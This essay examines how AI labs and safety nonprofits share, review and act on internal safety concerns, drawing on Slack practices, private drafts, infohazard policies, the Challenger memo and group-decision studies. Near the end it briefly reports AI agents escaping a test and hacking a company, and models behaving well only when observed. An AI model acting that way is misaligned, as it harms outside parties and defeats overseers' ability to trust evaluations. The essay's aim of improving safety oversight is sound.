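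Amodei's frankness depends on trust. He told Patel that a leader can be "entirely unfiltered" with a company of trusted people, and for a long time he had reason to think so. *Dario's big leak* (Heath 2026) found only two of his notes to staff that had ever leaked. Even so, Anthropic does not give every employee access to everything. Robin Larson, its first IT employee, says in Slack's *Scaling Smarter* that connecting Claude to the chat system made the company think hard about compartmentalization, which means keeping some material from people and programs without permission to see it.

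### OpenAI's workspaces and Google's documents

The fullest account of how OpenAI communicates is *Reflections on OpenAI* (2025), by Calvin French-Owen, an engineer who worked there for about a year. Chat had almost entirely replaced email, and he saw Sam Altman, the chief executive, and Greg Brockman, the president, regularly join conversations. Altman also sends messages to the whole staff. In one, sent after an outcry among tech workers over a killing in Minnesota, he wrote that US immigration enforcement was "going too far", according to Hashim's *Dario Amodei's warnings don't add up*.

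But OpenAI had several Slack workspaces with different permissions. Each had its own members and channels, and people without access to a workspace could not search it or see its channel names, so even an "open" channel could be hidden from much of the company. French-Owen adds that OpenAI guarded its revenue and spending figures more closely than other information, and that he could not tell anyone in detail what he was working on. He attributes the secrecy to the intense outside scrutiny of the company.

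He also says that many people at OpenAI worked on safety, mostly on practical dangers such as bioweapons and self-harm, but that the company published little of their work and should have published much more. Other labs cannot learn from unpublished work. If an OpenAI tester had already found that a length limit spoils this kind of test, the hypothetical evaluator would have to discover it again. Unpublished work can still be open to colleagues, though, so this doesn't prove that OpenAI hid safety problems from its own staff.

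French-Owen's account covers one engineer's year on the product side, and the accounts of Anthropic come mostly from its executives, so comparing them isn't enough to show that Anthropic is the more open company.

Google DeepMind is harder to describe because its staff have said much less in public about who can read internal documents. Google's engineers traditionally write a design document before they build anything substantial. It explains the problem, the proposed solution and the alternatives the author rejected, and colleagues comment in the margins. A section on rejected alternatives would also suit a safety test, because an author who had to explain why the software limits the length of answers might have noticed the problem before the evaluator did.

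Google as a whole was once famous for letting employees read each other's work, but in November 2019 it fired four employees, saying that they had searched for and opened material outside the scope of their jobs. The employees said that Google was punishing them for organizing their colleagues. Whoever was right, the rest of the staff learned that they could get into trouble for reading a document the system let them open. An evaluator with that worry may decide not to look at another team's test results, even if they would settle her doubt. A lab that uses access tiers should state plainly that staff may read whatever the system shows them, and should restrict access to anything it doesn't want them to read.

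### Seventeen hours of reading a week

If 500 employees each wrote 500 words a week in their notebooks, they would produce 250,000 words, which would take a colleague about 17 hours to read at 250 words a minute. If all 5,300 of Anthropic's employees wrote as much, reading it would take about 177 hours, more than the 168 hours in a week.

Growth has quickly made this worse. In a promotional video from Salesforce, which owns Slack, an Anthropic employee says she joined when the company had a couple of hundred people. By the time of the 2025 video, it had 1,600 people and, she says, "a thousand different channels". The table uses Anthropic's real headcounts but assumes that one employee in ten writes 500 words a week and that a conscientious reader spends half an hour a day on notebooks.

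| Date | Staff | Active notebooks | Hours a week to read them all | Share the reader gets through |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2024 | 940 | 94 | 3.1 | 80% |
| 2025 | 1,600 | 160 | 5.3 | 47% |
| February 2026 | 2,500 | 250 | 8.3 | 30% |
| September 2026 | 5,300 | 530 | 17.7 | 14% |

In under two years, the same diligent reader goes from reading most of what colleagues write to reading one notebook in seven. Every post is as open as before, but the chance that a particular person reads it has fallen by more than four-fifths.

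Employees tend to read posts by senior people and posts on subjects that interest them. New engineers read Avasare's notebook because he runs their department, and they have no such reason to read the evaluator's. When OpenAI first sold company merchandise to its staff, demand brought down the online shop, and French-Owen remembers an internal post that went around explaining how to get an order through anyway.

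Memos on dull subjects are at a serious disadvantage. French-Owen says that most research at OpenAI happened because somebody gave a researcher an irresistible puzzle, and that people tended to neglect anything they considered boring or already solved. A safety concern about a length limit in grading software would attract far fewer replies than an essay on whether AI will escape human control, even if the length limit were the more urgent problem that week.

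According to French-Owen, someone at OpenAI would also probably read and consider a viral tweet about the company. A friend of his joked that the company ran on "twitter vibes". This gives frustrated employees an unfortunate incentive to complain publicly, since a stranger's popular tweet may get a faster hearing than a colleague's careful internal post.

Whether a post succeeds depends partly on luck, even after the chief executive has read it. Amodei told Patel he worries that someone will come into his office with a half-page memo and two minutes to choose between A and B, and that he will answer, "I have to eat lunch. Let's do B." The choice might turn out to be the most important one the company ever made.

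Companies can let an automatic digest select posts, as Anthropic does in one of its channels, or appoint people to read them. At aelerinya's organization, coaches read the posts in their own channels, comment on them, and mark one with a crown. The newsletter writer then chooses from the crowned posts. A lab could do something similar for safety concerns. If it divided the 500 notebooks among 20 readers, each would read 25, which takes 50 minutes a week. The total is still about 17 hours, but every post would have at least one reader who did not already follow its author. The readers would need some technical knowledge, or they would crown the essay on human control and skip the post about the length limit.

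### Why openness gets harder

Openness also becomes riskier as the number of readers grows. As a rough illustration, suppose that Amodei had written 100 long posts by March 2026 for an average of 1,000 readers, and that two of them leaked. Each reader would then have about a 1 in 50,000 chance of leaking any given post. With 5,300 equally trustworthy readers, about one post in ten would leak, five times the earlier rate.

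The new readers may also differ from the old ones. Nolan reports that most of Anthropic's early employees came from the community of people who worry about AI safety. They knew the arguments and knew each other. A blunt post about the dangers of the company's own model would not have shocked them, and they had strong reasons to keep it private. Someone who joined last month to sell software to banks might reasonably see the same post as a reason to contact a lawyer or a journalist.

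Albergotti (2026), in *Anthropic's Amodei grows up on the job*, writes that Amodei used to think aloud on Slack like a wise professor, but that anything he says might now become news. Amodei has had to apologize for a leaked post, so he has good reason to write more blandly. If he does, his staff will learn less about what he believes, including how worried he is about the next model.

Anthropic's stock-market listing adds a legal reason for caution. Employees of a listed company may not trade on important information that the public lacks, and news that a failed safety test could delay a major model might well count. If the evaluator posts her finding in an open channel, the lab may have to stop thousands of employees from selling shares until it announces the delay. Its lawyers would much prefer that she tell five people. That is reasonable, but a lab that follows their preference completely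 will make safety concerns harder to find when they matter most to the business. It could instead stop all staff from trading in the weeks before each big launch, so that an open discussion creates no extra problem.

Need-to-know rules also fail, and people who find them impractical will ignore them. Before its listing, Anthropic told some of the 22 banks selling its shares to put no more than four people each on the deal, according to Khaleej Times' *Like SpaceX, Anthropic ran an unusual IPO process, chafing some bankers* (2026). A source thought the company feared leaks. The banks found a way around the limit, and Reuters printed many details of the draft prospectus weeks before Anthropic published it.

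### Signs that the open channels have stopped working

While working at OpenAI, French-Owen regularly read news about the company in the press before the company announced it internally. An occasional scoop is unavoidable, but when it happens every week, managers are keeping from colleagues what reporters already know, which does harm without much benefit. Employees also learn that important things happen outside the official channels, so they have less reason to post a concern there.

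A company can also close a forum after an incident and never replace it. Google used to hold a weekly meeting where any employee could question its leaders. In November 2019 its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, made the meetings monthly and told staff that people had been coordinating to share the conversations outside the company. His complaint was fair, but employees who had leaked nothing lost most of their chances to ask a question. When a lab closes a biosecurity channel because somebody copied a dangerous answer from it, the lab could open another the same day for everything except the answers.

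The hardest sign for leaders to see is that the real discussion has moved to direct messages and private groups. *Doomsday conversations snowball at AI firms as workers urge caution*, by Isaac and Conger, reports that in September 2026 Anthropic employees used a group chat to discuss a colleague who had resigned over safety. One wrote that the colleague had only made public what they had all been saying. Full openness can itself drive people away. Quiroz-Gutierrez compares Amodei's style to the "radical transparency" of the investor Ray Dalio, who wants staff to criticize even senior colleagues openly, and notes that critics worry such bluntness makes some people more guarded.

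A lab can take its last ten decisions to release or delay a model and check where each important objection first appeared. It would learn more from this than from the share of its messages that are private, since that figure includes many messages unrelated to safety. If most of the objections began in direct messages and reached an open channel within a day or two, people are using private messages to test their ideas first. If the objections never left direct messages, an executive who sees none in the launch channel will assume that everyone agrees.

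## Drafting and reviewing long documents at safety nonprofits

People at safety nonprofits do much of their arguing in comments on a *private draft*, a shared document that only invited readers can open. More people see an objection there than in a direct message, but far fewer than in an open channel at a frontier lab.

Suppose a researcher at a nonprofit hears about the evaluator's cut-off answers and suspects that length limits have spoiled tests at other labs too. He can't delay a launch, so he can only write a report that labs and funders find convincing. He therefore wants friendly readers to find its mistakes before hostile ones do.

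### From rough draft to finished document

The writer first shows an outline to one or two colleagues, who can tell him if the whole idea is mistaken. If they think it is sound, he invites perhaps ten more readers, each chosen for what they can check, such as a statistician for the sample sizes and someone who has run such tests at a lab. They argue in the margins and suggest edits, and he produces the second draft by accepting the ones he agrees with. After a few weeks he publishes the report, sends it only to the labs concerned, or shelves it.

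Coefficient Giving's *Grantmaking Process* describes a more formal version. An employee who wants to fund a project usually starts with a short write-up for senior colleagues, so they can raise doubts before the applicant spends about 20 hours answering questions. The investigation typically takes one to three months. The employee then expands the write-up and sends it to the people who approve grants, who often decide within two weeks. Over 99.5% of the grants they approve at this point are eventually paid, so colleagues need to raise any doubts before then.

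The funder has since reduced its review of grants. In September 2026 it announced in *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* that a typical grant needs active approval from only one person besides the employee who investigated it. Twelve days after the first conversation, it approved $10 million for an institute that will encourage mathematicians to work on AI safety. The funder expects to commit over $1 billion to technical AI safety and related work in 2026, about six times as much as in 2024. Colleagues who know something unfavorable about an applicant now have less time to say so and may never see the write-up, though moving quickly makes sense if powerful AI is only a few years away.

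### The 2019 question about private documents

In 2019 Wei Dai, best known for an early design for digital money, asked publicly why so much discussion of AI safety happened in Google Docs. The drafts he had seen often drew about ten times as many comments as a typical post on the Alignment Forum, a public site for technical researchers. Some of the commenters almost never wrote in public. Authors left many comments out of the finished document because they disagreed with them or had no room, so the public never saw those arguments.

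The factor of ten probably overstates the difference. Some comments only corrected typos, and authors invite people they expect to respond. A published post may also have already received private comments, which leaves readers less to say.

People who liked private drafts gave Wei Dai several reasons. Authors can choose the critics most likely to improve the work, and by asking them, they take on an implicit duty to engage with their feedback, which they don't owe to every commenter on a public post. Authors can also make embarrassing mistakes without leaving them on the internet forever.

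Commenters save effort too. One said that polishing a comment for the public took three to five times as long, which often put them off commenting at all. The software also helps by showing each comment beside the line it is about. In the invented example, the statistician can highlight a percentage and write "this looks too high, not sure why". Few statisticians would post that publicly under their own name, though it might be the most useful comment the author gets.

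### Arguments lost and readers left out

Private drafts can also make people more nervous. One participant in the 2019 discussion feared that making a dumb comment would mean not being invited to read the next draft. This person had seen a couple of important unpublished drafts only after hearing about them by accident and asking for access. Others recognized the feeling, though one said it was neither strong nor common. A reader with that worry will hold back the half-formed objections that private drafts are meant to encourage.

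People who know nobody in the field have a harder time getting drafts reviewed. *Private alignment research sharing and coordination*, a 2022 proposal by an independent researcher, describes a hypothetical person who discovers a technique that might make models safer but would also help companies build more powerful ones. Publishing it is risky, and the discoverer has no trusted contacts to show a draft to. The author suggested a shared private library where anyone could submit work but very few could read it, and then asked about a dozen people in the field for their views. They thought it might be useful, but they didn't need it themselves and none was eager to help run it, perhaps because they already had colleagues to send drafts to.

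David Krueger, a professor at the University of Montreal, has written about why safety researchers outside universities don't publish in the usual academic venues. According to Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, one reason they give is that everyone they want to talk to already works with them. (Transformer was writing about the field of its main funder, Coefficient Giving.) Academic peer review would bring in reviewers from outside that group, but Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the nonprofit Apollo Research, says even the fastest conferences take about three months.

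Review inside a company can be worse than review at a nonprofit. A former OpenAI employee told Transformer that policy, communications and legal staff closely reviewed papers before release, and that most of their feedback concerned how the work would look. Researchers who expected a refusal had less reason to start a project. An author at a nonprofit may choose critics who are too friendly, but those critics are at least trying to find out whether the report is right.

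### An assumption that nobody in the margins disputed

After asking his question, Wei Dai got access to a small sample of private documents by governance researchers, who study how governments and companies should manage AI, and he thought the sample was fairly representative. The authors all seemed to assume that a lab could make advanced AI both safe and competitive by spending a reasonable amount on safety research. On that view, the main danger is a race in which labs skimp on safety to get ahead. Many technical researchers doubted that any feasible amount of spending would be enough. If they are right, governments may have to stop or slow AI development, which calls for a very different kind of agreement.

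An author's choice of readers can let such a gap persist for years. Suppose that one in twenty governance researchers doubts that safe AI is affordable, and half of technical researchers do. A governance researcher who invites ten other governance researchers to review a draft has a 40% chance of including at least one doubter. If three of the ten are technical researchers instead, the chance rises to 91%.

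A reviewer with doubts still has to speak up, and one who rejects a document's whole premise may correct the typos instead, then do the same with the next draft. When a critic objects in public, later authors can find the objection and readers can ask why they ignored it. Somebody has to repeat a private objection in every document.

Some people never put their doubts in a document. Wei Dai knew of someone who left a safety organization partly because they had come to think the problem was too hard. Another researcher told him privately that they had little idea how their work would lead to safe AI. As far as he knew, that researcher had never written this publicly.

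The governance researchers may have had doubts that their documents didn't express. One participant, whose view lay between the two camps, put the chance of extreme global cooperation at about 5% and was glad that some colleagues worked on more achievable measures, which would also build their credibility. Someone who thinks that way could share the technical researchers' doubts and still write about races between labs. But they should state those doubts in the document, or readers will take its optimistic premise as their honest estimate.

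### Reasoning transparency

Readers who never saw the margin discussion need another way to judge which parts of a finished document are solid. *Reasoning transparency* means stating how confident the author is, why, and what evidence carries the weight. Muehlhauser (2017) set out the practice for Open Philanthropy, with three main rules:

- Open with a summary of the main conclusions, with links to the sections that support them.
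- Say which arguments or pieces of evidence matter most to those conclusions.
- For each major claim, say how confident you are and what kind of support you have.

The third rule changes individual sentences the most. In his report on insomnia, Muehlhauser wrote "Supposedly (I haven't checked)" before the claim that wrist-worn motion trackers agree well with sleep-laboratory recordings, which an ordinary report might have stated without qualification. Readers can therefore tell that he is repeating other people's summaries and has not read the original studies.

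The researcher with the report on length limits could make the same kind of change. His first draft says:

> Length limits have distorted dangerous-capability tests across the industry.

After revision it says:

I think there's a 70% chance that length limits have distorted tests at two or more labs. I read one lab's grading code and spoke to testers at two others, who asked me not to name them. I haven't rerun any test.

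An executive might dismiss the first version as an exaggeration. She can see from the second that the concern depends heavily on two conversations, and that her staff could settle it for her lab by rerunning one test. The 70% could still be badly wrong. Muehlhauser promises only that readers will know what an author is claiming, not that the author's probabilities are accurate.

He also wants authors to disclose what they believed before they began. In his report on consciousness, he warned readers that he had held its four main assumptions before starting, and that confirmation bias might have made him surer of them. A researcher who has thought for years that labs are careless should say so when reporting that their tests are careless.

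All this takes time. GiveWell, which recommends charities to donors, put 125 endnotes in one review of a malaria charity, and Muehlhauser thinks most authors shouldn't go that far. He also found it hard to follow his own rules. One of his earlier reports, on carbohydrates and obesity, didn't make clear that randomized trials had mattered most to his conclusion.

*Limits to Legibility* raises a more serious objection. A Go grandmaster who had to play only the moves he could best justify would play worse, because much of his skill is intuition. Under a strong norm of explaining everything, people may also invent arguments for conclusions they reached some other way. Muehlhauser partly avoids this problem by accepting general intuitions and vague impressions as support. But this works only if readers accept them too, because staff will soon stop labeling their hunches if a manager ignores every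 concern marked "just a hunch".

### Research that stays private by default

In 2018 MIRI decided to keep most of its research results internal, not just drafts, unless someone explicitly decided to release them, usually because of a specific benefit to safety. MIRI's *2018 Update* (2018), by its executive director Nate Soares, explains that a better theory of how to control AI might also help people build more powerful AI.

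Soares compared two kinds of discovery. Interval arithmetic, which keeps track of rounding errors, makes results more trustworthy without making computers faster, so publishing it is harmless. Probability theory can't sort photographs of cats by itself, but it was central to discovering the machine learning methods that can. MIRI could not tell in advance which kind of discovery it would make.

Soares also argued that secrecy helps people think. Researchers had avoided some ideas because they hadn't yet decided whether the ideas were safe to share. They reported thinking more freely at closed retreats, where everyone knew that nothing would be shared outside the group. The case for private drafts is similar, except that MIRI feared helping the wrong people as well as looking foolish.

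MIRI said it expected secrecy to make it harder to recruit, get useful criticism from outside, and show donors that its work deserved support. Secrecy also weakens internal dissent, because an employee who thinks a line of research is failing can't easily ask an outside expert to look at it.

MIRI still predicted that its research would go much faster overall. Jack Clark, then OpenAI's policy director, said in Axios' *Breaking with tradition, AI research group goes radio silent* (2018) that the experiment would at least generate data about the consequences. But the best evidence on whether the research went faster would be the research itself, which MIRI was keeping private. MIRI turned towards policy and outreach with its *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update*. Outreach requires publishing, though MIRI could still apply the 2018 rule to any technical research it does.

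Conjecture, an AI safety company, wrote more detailed rules. Its *Internal Infohazard Policy* (2022) covers information that could speed up the development of powerful AI, such as code that trains models faster, but excludes information that would only embarrass the company. Each project is secret (shared only with named individuals), private (shared with named groups) or public, and every secret or private project has a document that lists who knows about it.

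The company justified the lists by calculating the risk of leaks. If each of 30 people has a 95% chance of keeping all the company's secrets, and people leak independently of one another, the chance that all 30 keep them is only 21%. The table adds the same calculation for smaller groups.

| Each person's chance of keeping the secrets | 5 people | 10 people | 30 people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 95% | 90% | 74% |
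| 95% | 77% | 60% | 21% |
| 90% | 59% | 35% | 4% |

The rules make it much easier to restrict access to a project than to widen it. Any employee can ask to start a project as a secret, and the answer is yes by default. To publish a private project, every member must agree, and so must a strong majority of trusted outsiders. If each of five members independently has a 90% chance of agreeing, the chance that all five agree is 59%.

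Conjecture also tells staff to share secret and private information aloud and keep it out of writing when possible. An employee who thinks a secret project is too dangerous to continue may discuss it only with people on the project's list. That list always includes the company's "infohazard coordinator", Connor Leahy, who was also its chief executive, so she can always raise the concern with him. But if he disagrees, there may be no record that she ever raised it. The company could protect its secrets and still record who objected, when, and who answered, by leaving out technical detail.

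Conjecture's employees sign nondisclosure agreements that repeat its information hazard policy, but critics have pointed out that the company's leaders can change the policy whenever they like. The policy is also on the company's website as *Information Hazard Policy*. That page is still dated July 2022, so staff may no longer follow every rule in it.

### Lightcone publishes its own doubts

Lightcone, the nonprofit that runs the forum LessWrong, operated an office in Berkeley from August 2021 for people working on AI risk and related causes. It spent about $110,000 a month on rent, food and contractors. In January 2023 it told the office's users on Slack that the office would close, and two months later it published those messages as *Shutting Down the Lightcone Offices*.

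When Lightcone closed its office, its head, Oliver Habryka, wrote that he no longer trusted the community he had helped to build, especially since the collapse of FTX, a fraudulent cryptocurrency exchange with close ties to that community. He worried that people who feared AI had sped up its development by helping to found the leading labs. He said he was only marginally better at judging the moral character of Anthropic's leaders than that of FTX's. He also admitted giving in to social pressure to exclude interesting but awkward people from the office, which he said was probably a terrible mistake.

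Habryka complained that influential people had asked him to delete forum posts and comments or threaten the writers with moderation. Some of the posts said that OpenAI didn't seem to take the safety of advanced AI very seriously, so the requests bear directly on which concerns get heard. He said none of these people had first posted a reply arguing their side. Habryka gave no names, so the accused could not answer, but he received the requests himself and gained little by revealing them.

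The messages are unusually good evidence of what an organization's leaders thought, because Habryka wrote some of them in October 2022, months before anyone published them. But they were never fully private, since he knew that the office's users, who came from several organizations, would read them.

Lightcone's later rules for its own staff, published around November 2025 as *Two can keep a secret if one is dead*, encourage even more sharing. Staff should avoid direct messages and resist outsiders' routine requests for confidentiality. Lightcone prefers conversation to writing for everyday work, as Conjecture does for secrets, but it wants at least two employees at any important meeting with outsiders. They can then compare notes in Slack, and it is less likely that only one person knows what was said. The rule would help a nonprofit whose researcher hears about a flawed test over coffee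 with someone from a lab.

### Funders now publish fewer of their reasons

It is hard to dispute a funder's grant decision without knowing the reasons for it. In 2007 Holden Karnofsky, who later co-founded Open Philanthropy, attacked large foundations for keeping their data and reasoning confidential. He called this secrecy "a gigantic pile of the most unbelievably mind-blowing arrogance of all time". He revisited that line in *Some Thoughts on Public Discourse*.

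His own foundation did better for years. According to Open Philanthropy's *Our process for publishing grant pages*, communications staff drafted a page explaining each grant they decided to publish and the reasons for it, and the employee who had investigated the grant checked the text. The foundation stopped producing these pages in mid-2025. Coefficient Giving's *Our Process for Publishing Grants* says that the vast majority of grants still appear in a database, with rare exceptions where publicity could endanger a grantee or undermine the work. Since September 2026 the organization has also had a Substack, which it announced as the "front page" for its staff's thinking. Outsiders can read the staff's general arguments there but will find it harder to learn why a particular applicant got money.

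EA Funds, another funder, made a similar change. Its managers used to publish reports explaining their grants. *EA Funds has a public grants database* calls those reports excellent but time-consuming, and introduces a database of grant summaries and amounts. Lightcone avoided most of that work by copying out messages it had already written. A funder could do the same with its internal write-ups, but it would have to remove confidential remarks about applicants, and employees would write less frankly if they expected publication.

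It is less clear how METR and Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to control AI models that might misbehave, treat their drafts. METR's founder and several of its researchers came from frontier labs, according to Transformer, and Redwood's chief scientist helped with an independent investigation of OpenAI agents that hacked another company. When either organization writes about a lab, outsiders would benefit from knowing whether the lab read the draft and what changes it requested. A paragraph at the end of each report could name the outside readers and give the main objections the authors rejected, which would also preserve some of the arguments that Wei Dai saw disappear with the drafts.

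## Getting a written concern read and answered

The hypothetical evaluator has posted her memo in the channel that the launch executives read. Whether they order the rerun will depend on her evidence, but also on her rank, how well she writes, what they already believe, how close the launch is and whether anyone has to answer her. A clear and correct warning can still change nothing, as happened before the loss of the space shuttle Challenger in 1986.

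### The Challenger memo

Roger Boisjoly was an engineer at Morton Thiokol, which made the shuttle's booster rockets. Rubber rings in the joints between booster segments kept hot gas from escaping. In mid-1985 engineers found that gas on an earlier flight had burned past one ring and damaged its backup. On 31 July Boisjoly wrote to Robert Lund, the company's vice-president for engineering, that the same failure in one of the main joints would be "a catastrophe of the highest order". He said plainly that it would kill people, and asked for a full-time team to fix the joint.

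Thiokol set up a task force in August but gave it few people. In October another engineer, Bob Ebeling, opened a memo with the word "HELP!" and complained of constant delays to the task force's work. Meanwhile, five more shuttle missions flew and returned safely.

On 27 January 1986, when a freezing night was forecast, Thiokol's engineers told NASA on a conference call that it should not launch below 53°F, the lowest temperature at which the seals had flown. Lund presented that recommendation himself. NASA's managers attacked it, and Thiokol's people left the call to confer. One of Thiokol's senior managers told Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Lund changed his mind, and Thiokol approved the launch. It was 36°F the next morning when a seal failed and all seven astronauts died.

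The memo had reached the right person, who acted on it and six months later briefly took the engineers' side. But Boisjoly had asked for a team. He hadn't mentioned cold or named any condition under which the shuttle should stay on the ground. If Thiokol and NASA had agreed on a minimum temperature in August, with no shuttle waiting on the pad, the managers would have had to break a rule to launch in January, rather than just win an argument.

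The memo was also internal to Thiokol. The presidential commission that investigated the accident found that the NASA officials who gave final approval didn't know about the engineers' objections. Boisjoly also testified that when someone on the call asked him to quantify his concern, he couldn't, and said only that the cold was "away from goodness".

The company had the data for a better answer. The engineers had concentrated on flights with damaged seals, and one of those had launched in warm weather, so cold looked like a weak explanation. The commission also counted the flights without seal damage, and found that seals had been damaged on 3 of the 20 flights launched at 66°F or warmer and on all 4 of the colder ones.

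Hindsight makes the managers look worse than they were. They had seen 24 shuttle flights return, and each one seemed to show that the seals were good enough. The evaluator's memo is better than Boisjoly's in one respect, because it specifies a result that would justify a delay, 48 passes out of 90. She should get the executives to accept that figure before anyone runs the test.

### Facts that only one person knows

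Everyone at the launch meeting will know that the model scored 26%, but perhaps one person will know about the cut-off answers. Psychologists have studied this situation since Stasser and Titus (1985), in *Pooling of Unshared Information in Group Decision Making*, asked groups of four students to choose among three imaginary candidates for student president. Candidate A was the best, with eight good points against four each for B and C. All three had four bad points.

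In some groups, every member read everything, while in the others each member read all four of A's bad points but only two of his good ones. The four members had all eight good points between them, so they could have put together the full list by comparing notes. The experimenters had also warned them that their colleagues might know things they didn't.

| What each member read | Members favoring A before discussion | Members favoring A afterwards | Groups choosing A |
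|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 67% | 85% | 83% |
| Part of it, slanted towards B | 25% | 20% | 24% |
| Part of it, slanted towards B for two members and C for the other two | 21% | 17% | 12% |

Talking didn't help the groups with scattered facts. Stasser and Titus had expected the split groups in the last row to do better, because members who disagree have a reason to explain themselves, but those groups did no better. Only seven groups with scattered facts chose A, and all seven happened to start with at least two members who liked him.

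One cause is that a fact is more likely to come up when more people know it. Suppose each of the twelve people at the launch meeting has a 30% chance of mentioning any given fact they know. The 26% score, which all twelve know, is 99% likely to come up. If only one of them has read the evaluator's memo, the chance that anyone mentions the cut-off answers is 30%. If two more read it beforehand, the chance rises to 66%. The evaluator should persuade two people who will be at the meeting to read her current draft before she spends another afternoon polishing it.

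Later studies mostly agree. Lu, Yuan and McLeod combined 65 of them in 2012 and found that groups were eight times less likely to reach the best decision when members held different facts than when everyone had all the facts, according to *Interpersonal heart rate synchrony predicts effective information processing*. *'I've Just Been Pretending I Can See This Stuff!'* (Nicholson, Hopthrow and colleagues, 2021) reports that the same analysis found a correlation of 0.56 between how many of the scattered facts a group brought up and how well it decided. The correlation with the share of the discussion spent on those facts was only 0.25. Raising a fact at all seems to matter more than dwelling on it, so a sentence on the first page of the launch memo about the cut-off answers could provide much of the benefit.

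The experimenters divided up the facts so that people would start out wrong, and most meetings begin with a less misleading split. The students also had little reason to care who won. But Lightle, Kagel and Arkes paid participants for good decisions and made sure they all wanted the same things from the choice, and groups still went wrong. The evaluator's problem also looks uncomfortably similar to the experimental setup, since the reassuring fact is the one everybody has.

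### Readers who have already decided

Sharing the fact may not be enough. Nicholson and colleagues cite one estimate that almost half of groups would still choose wrongly after sharing all their information, because members judge new facts by how well they fit their first preference.

Knowing what other people prefer makes this worse. Mojzisch and Schulz-Hardt gave participants invented information about which candidates the rest of their group preferred. Only 28% of them found the best candidate, compared with 61% of participants who were told nothing about preferences. Among real groups, 40% succeeded when members exchanged facts before preferences, compared with 7% when they started with preferences.

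This is awkward for decision memos, which usually open with a recommendation. Twelve readers learn from the first line of the launch memo that the head of the launch wants to go ahead. A lab could instead hand out the evidence, ask each reader to write down one fact that counts against the release, and only then reveal the recommendation. This would irritate busy executives, so it is worth doing only for decisions that are hard to reverse, such as releasing a model that anyone can download.

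People also think better of colleagues who confirm their views. In another experiment, participants rated a partner as more competent when the partner mentioned facts that supported the participants' preference. An executive eager to launch may therefore read the evaluator's memo and think the evaluator is a bit muddled. The same bias can favor the writer at a safety nonprofit, where staff who expect labs to be careless may welcome a report of carelessness without checking its arithmetic.

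Attempts to fix this have had mixed results. Making groups answer to an outside audience didn't help. When researchers told each member to argue for a different candidate, the groups shared more facts but made no better decisions. Appointing a devil's advocate improved decisions, though participants reported more personal friction. Groups that had learned to value criticism made better decisions than groups that valued consensus.

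Nicholson and colleagues tried a gentler method. They asked groups choosing a job candidate to imagine that their choice had gone badly wrong, explain why, and reconsider. The groups shared more information and made better choices. At a launch meeting, the chair could ask everyone to imagine that the model has just helped someone make a weapon, and to explain how they drew the wrong conclusion from the 26%. The evaluator could then raise the cut-off answers as part of the exercise, which takes less courage than objecting to the launch.

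### Rank and fluency

A junior evaluator might have waited longer for an answer than the senior staff who raised the alarm about Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

Psychologists once hoped that writing would keep high-status people from dominating group decisions. In a 1991 study, Dubrovsky, Kiesler and Sethna had groups of one graduate student and three first-year undergraduates make some decisions face to face and others by email. In person, the graduate student dominated the discussion and was often the first to back an option, which gave that option an advantage. Over email, the undergraduates participated more equally and were also often the first to back an option, and influence evened out.

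Later results were less encouraging. Weisband, Schneider and Connolly (1995), in *Computer-Mediated Communication and Social Information*, ran three experiments and found that status differences persisted in both electronic and face-to-face groups. *Overcoming social awareness in computer-supported groups* describes three-person groups in which junior members had no more influence on screen than in person. Its explanation is that people who know each other's rank but can't see or hear each other rely on rank even more.

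A workplace chat program shows the evaluator's name beside her message, and colleagues either know her rank or can look it up. Posting anonymously would remove her name, but everyone would guess who wrote the post because only a handful of testers could have noticed the length limit. Readers also need to know that the author has seen the raw answers. It would be more useful for a respected biosecurity specialist to check her six passes and reply "I've read these, and she's right" under her post. The evaluator would then have a second supporter, as the seven successful groups of students did.

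Fluency helps the writer in a similar way. In *Reflections on OpenAI*, French-Owen writes that the best ideas at the company tended to win, and that many capable leaders were poor at presenting or office politics. That is encouraging, but he would not have noticed a good idea in an unreadable post, just as Bryar would not have noticed one in a bad memo.

In 2006 the psychologist Daniel Oppenheimer reported that readers judged authors to be less intelligent when their text used needlessly long words. Another tester would understand the evaluator if she described her finding as "truncation artifacts confounding the autograder's elicitation estimate", but the executives need to hear that the software cut off the answers.

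### Risks that come with a number

The safety work French-Owen saw at OpenAI dealt mostly with practical dangers. Some people worked on theoretical ones, such as models that seek power or an "intelligence explosion" in which AI improves itself faster and faster, but he saw less attention to these.

That priority may well have been right. Hundreds of millions of people were using ChatGPT, some of them for medical advice or therapy. It could already harm them, and a team could find cases, count them and check whether a fix had worked. It is much harder to show now that a future model is 5% less likely to seek power. French-Owen says his colleagues measured everything in "pro subs", meaning paying subscribers. That habit makes it harder to get attention for a danger that no one has quantified.

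A theoretical risk can suddenly become practical. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had escaped from a test and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Staff at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind then gathered to discuss what to do, according to nine people who spoke to The New York Times, in a report that The Irish Times reprinted. They had already read plenty of arguments that such a thing could happen. The incident gave them a real example, but waiting for an accident to support an argument means letting the harm happen first.

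An easier way is to turn the worry into a prediction that can fail. Someone who fears that models will behave well only when observed could write, "If we hide the signs that this is a test, I expect the next model to break the rules at least twice as often. If it doesn't, I'll stop asking for a delay." The OpenAI researcher Daniel Selsam has warned that models are getting better at detecting when people are watching them, according to The New Voice of Ukraine's *OpenAI and Anthropic researchers warn new AI models may be too powerful*. If Selsam is right, a reassuring test score deserves less weight than it used to, even though it will still look more solid in a launch memo than an unmeasured worry.

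### Too early and too late

Both warnings came at a bad time to ask for a delay. Boisjoly wrote six months before the accident, when nobody had to decide about a particular launch. The engineers made their case again the night before, when everything was ready for launch.

AI products can leave even less time between the two. French-Owen's team at OpenAI built the coding product Codex in seven weeks, working until 11 or midnight most nights. On the last night, five of them stayed up until 4 a.m. to get the software running for an 8 a.m. announcement. Someone who raised a doubt at 2 a.m. would have been asking exhausted people to cancel what they were working so hard to finish.

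If the evaluator asks for the rerun now, it won't delay anything. If she waits until the evening before the launch, it will postpone announcements by two days and annoy customers, so the executives will want much stronger evidence.

The period after an accident is also a good time to raise a concern. Executives who have just had to explain an agent's escape to the press will probably read a memo about the risk of another. A researcher whose manager shelved a concern should send it again after an incident like the one at Hugging Face, with a note on what has changed.

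### Why people stop asking

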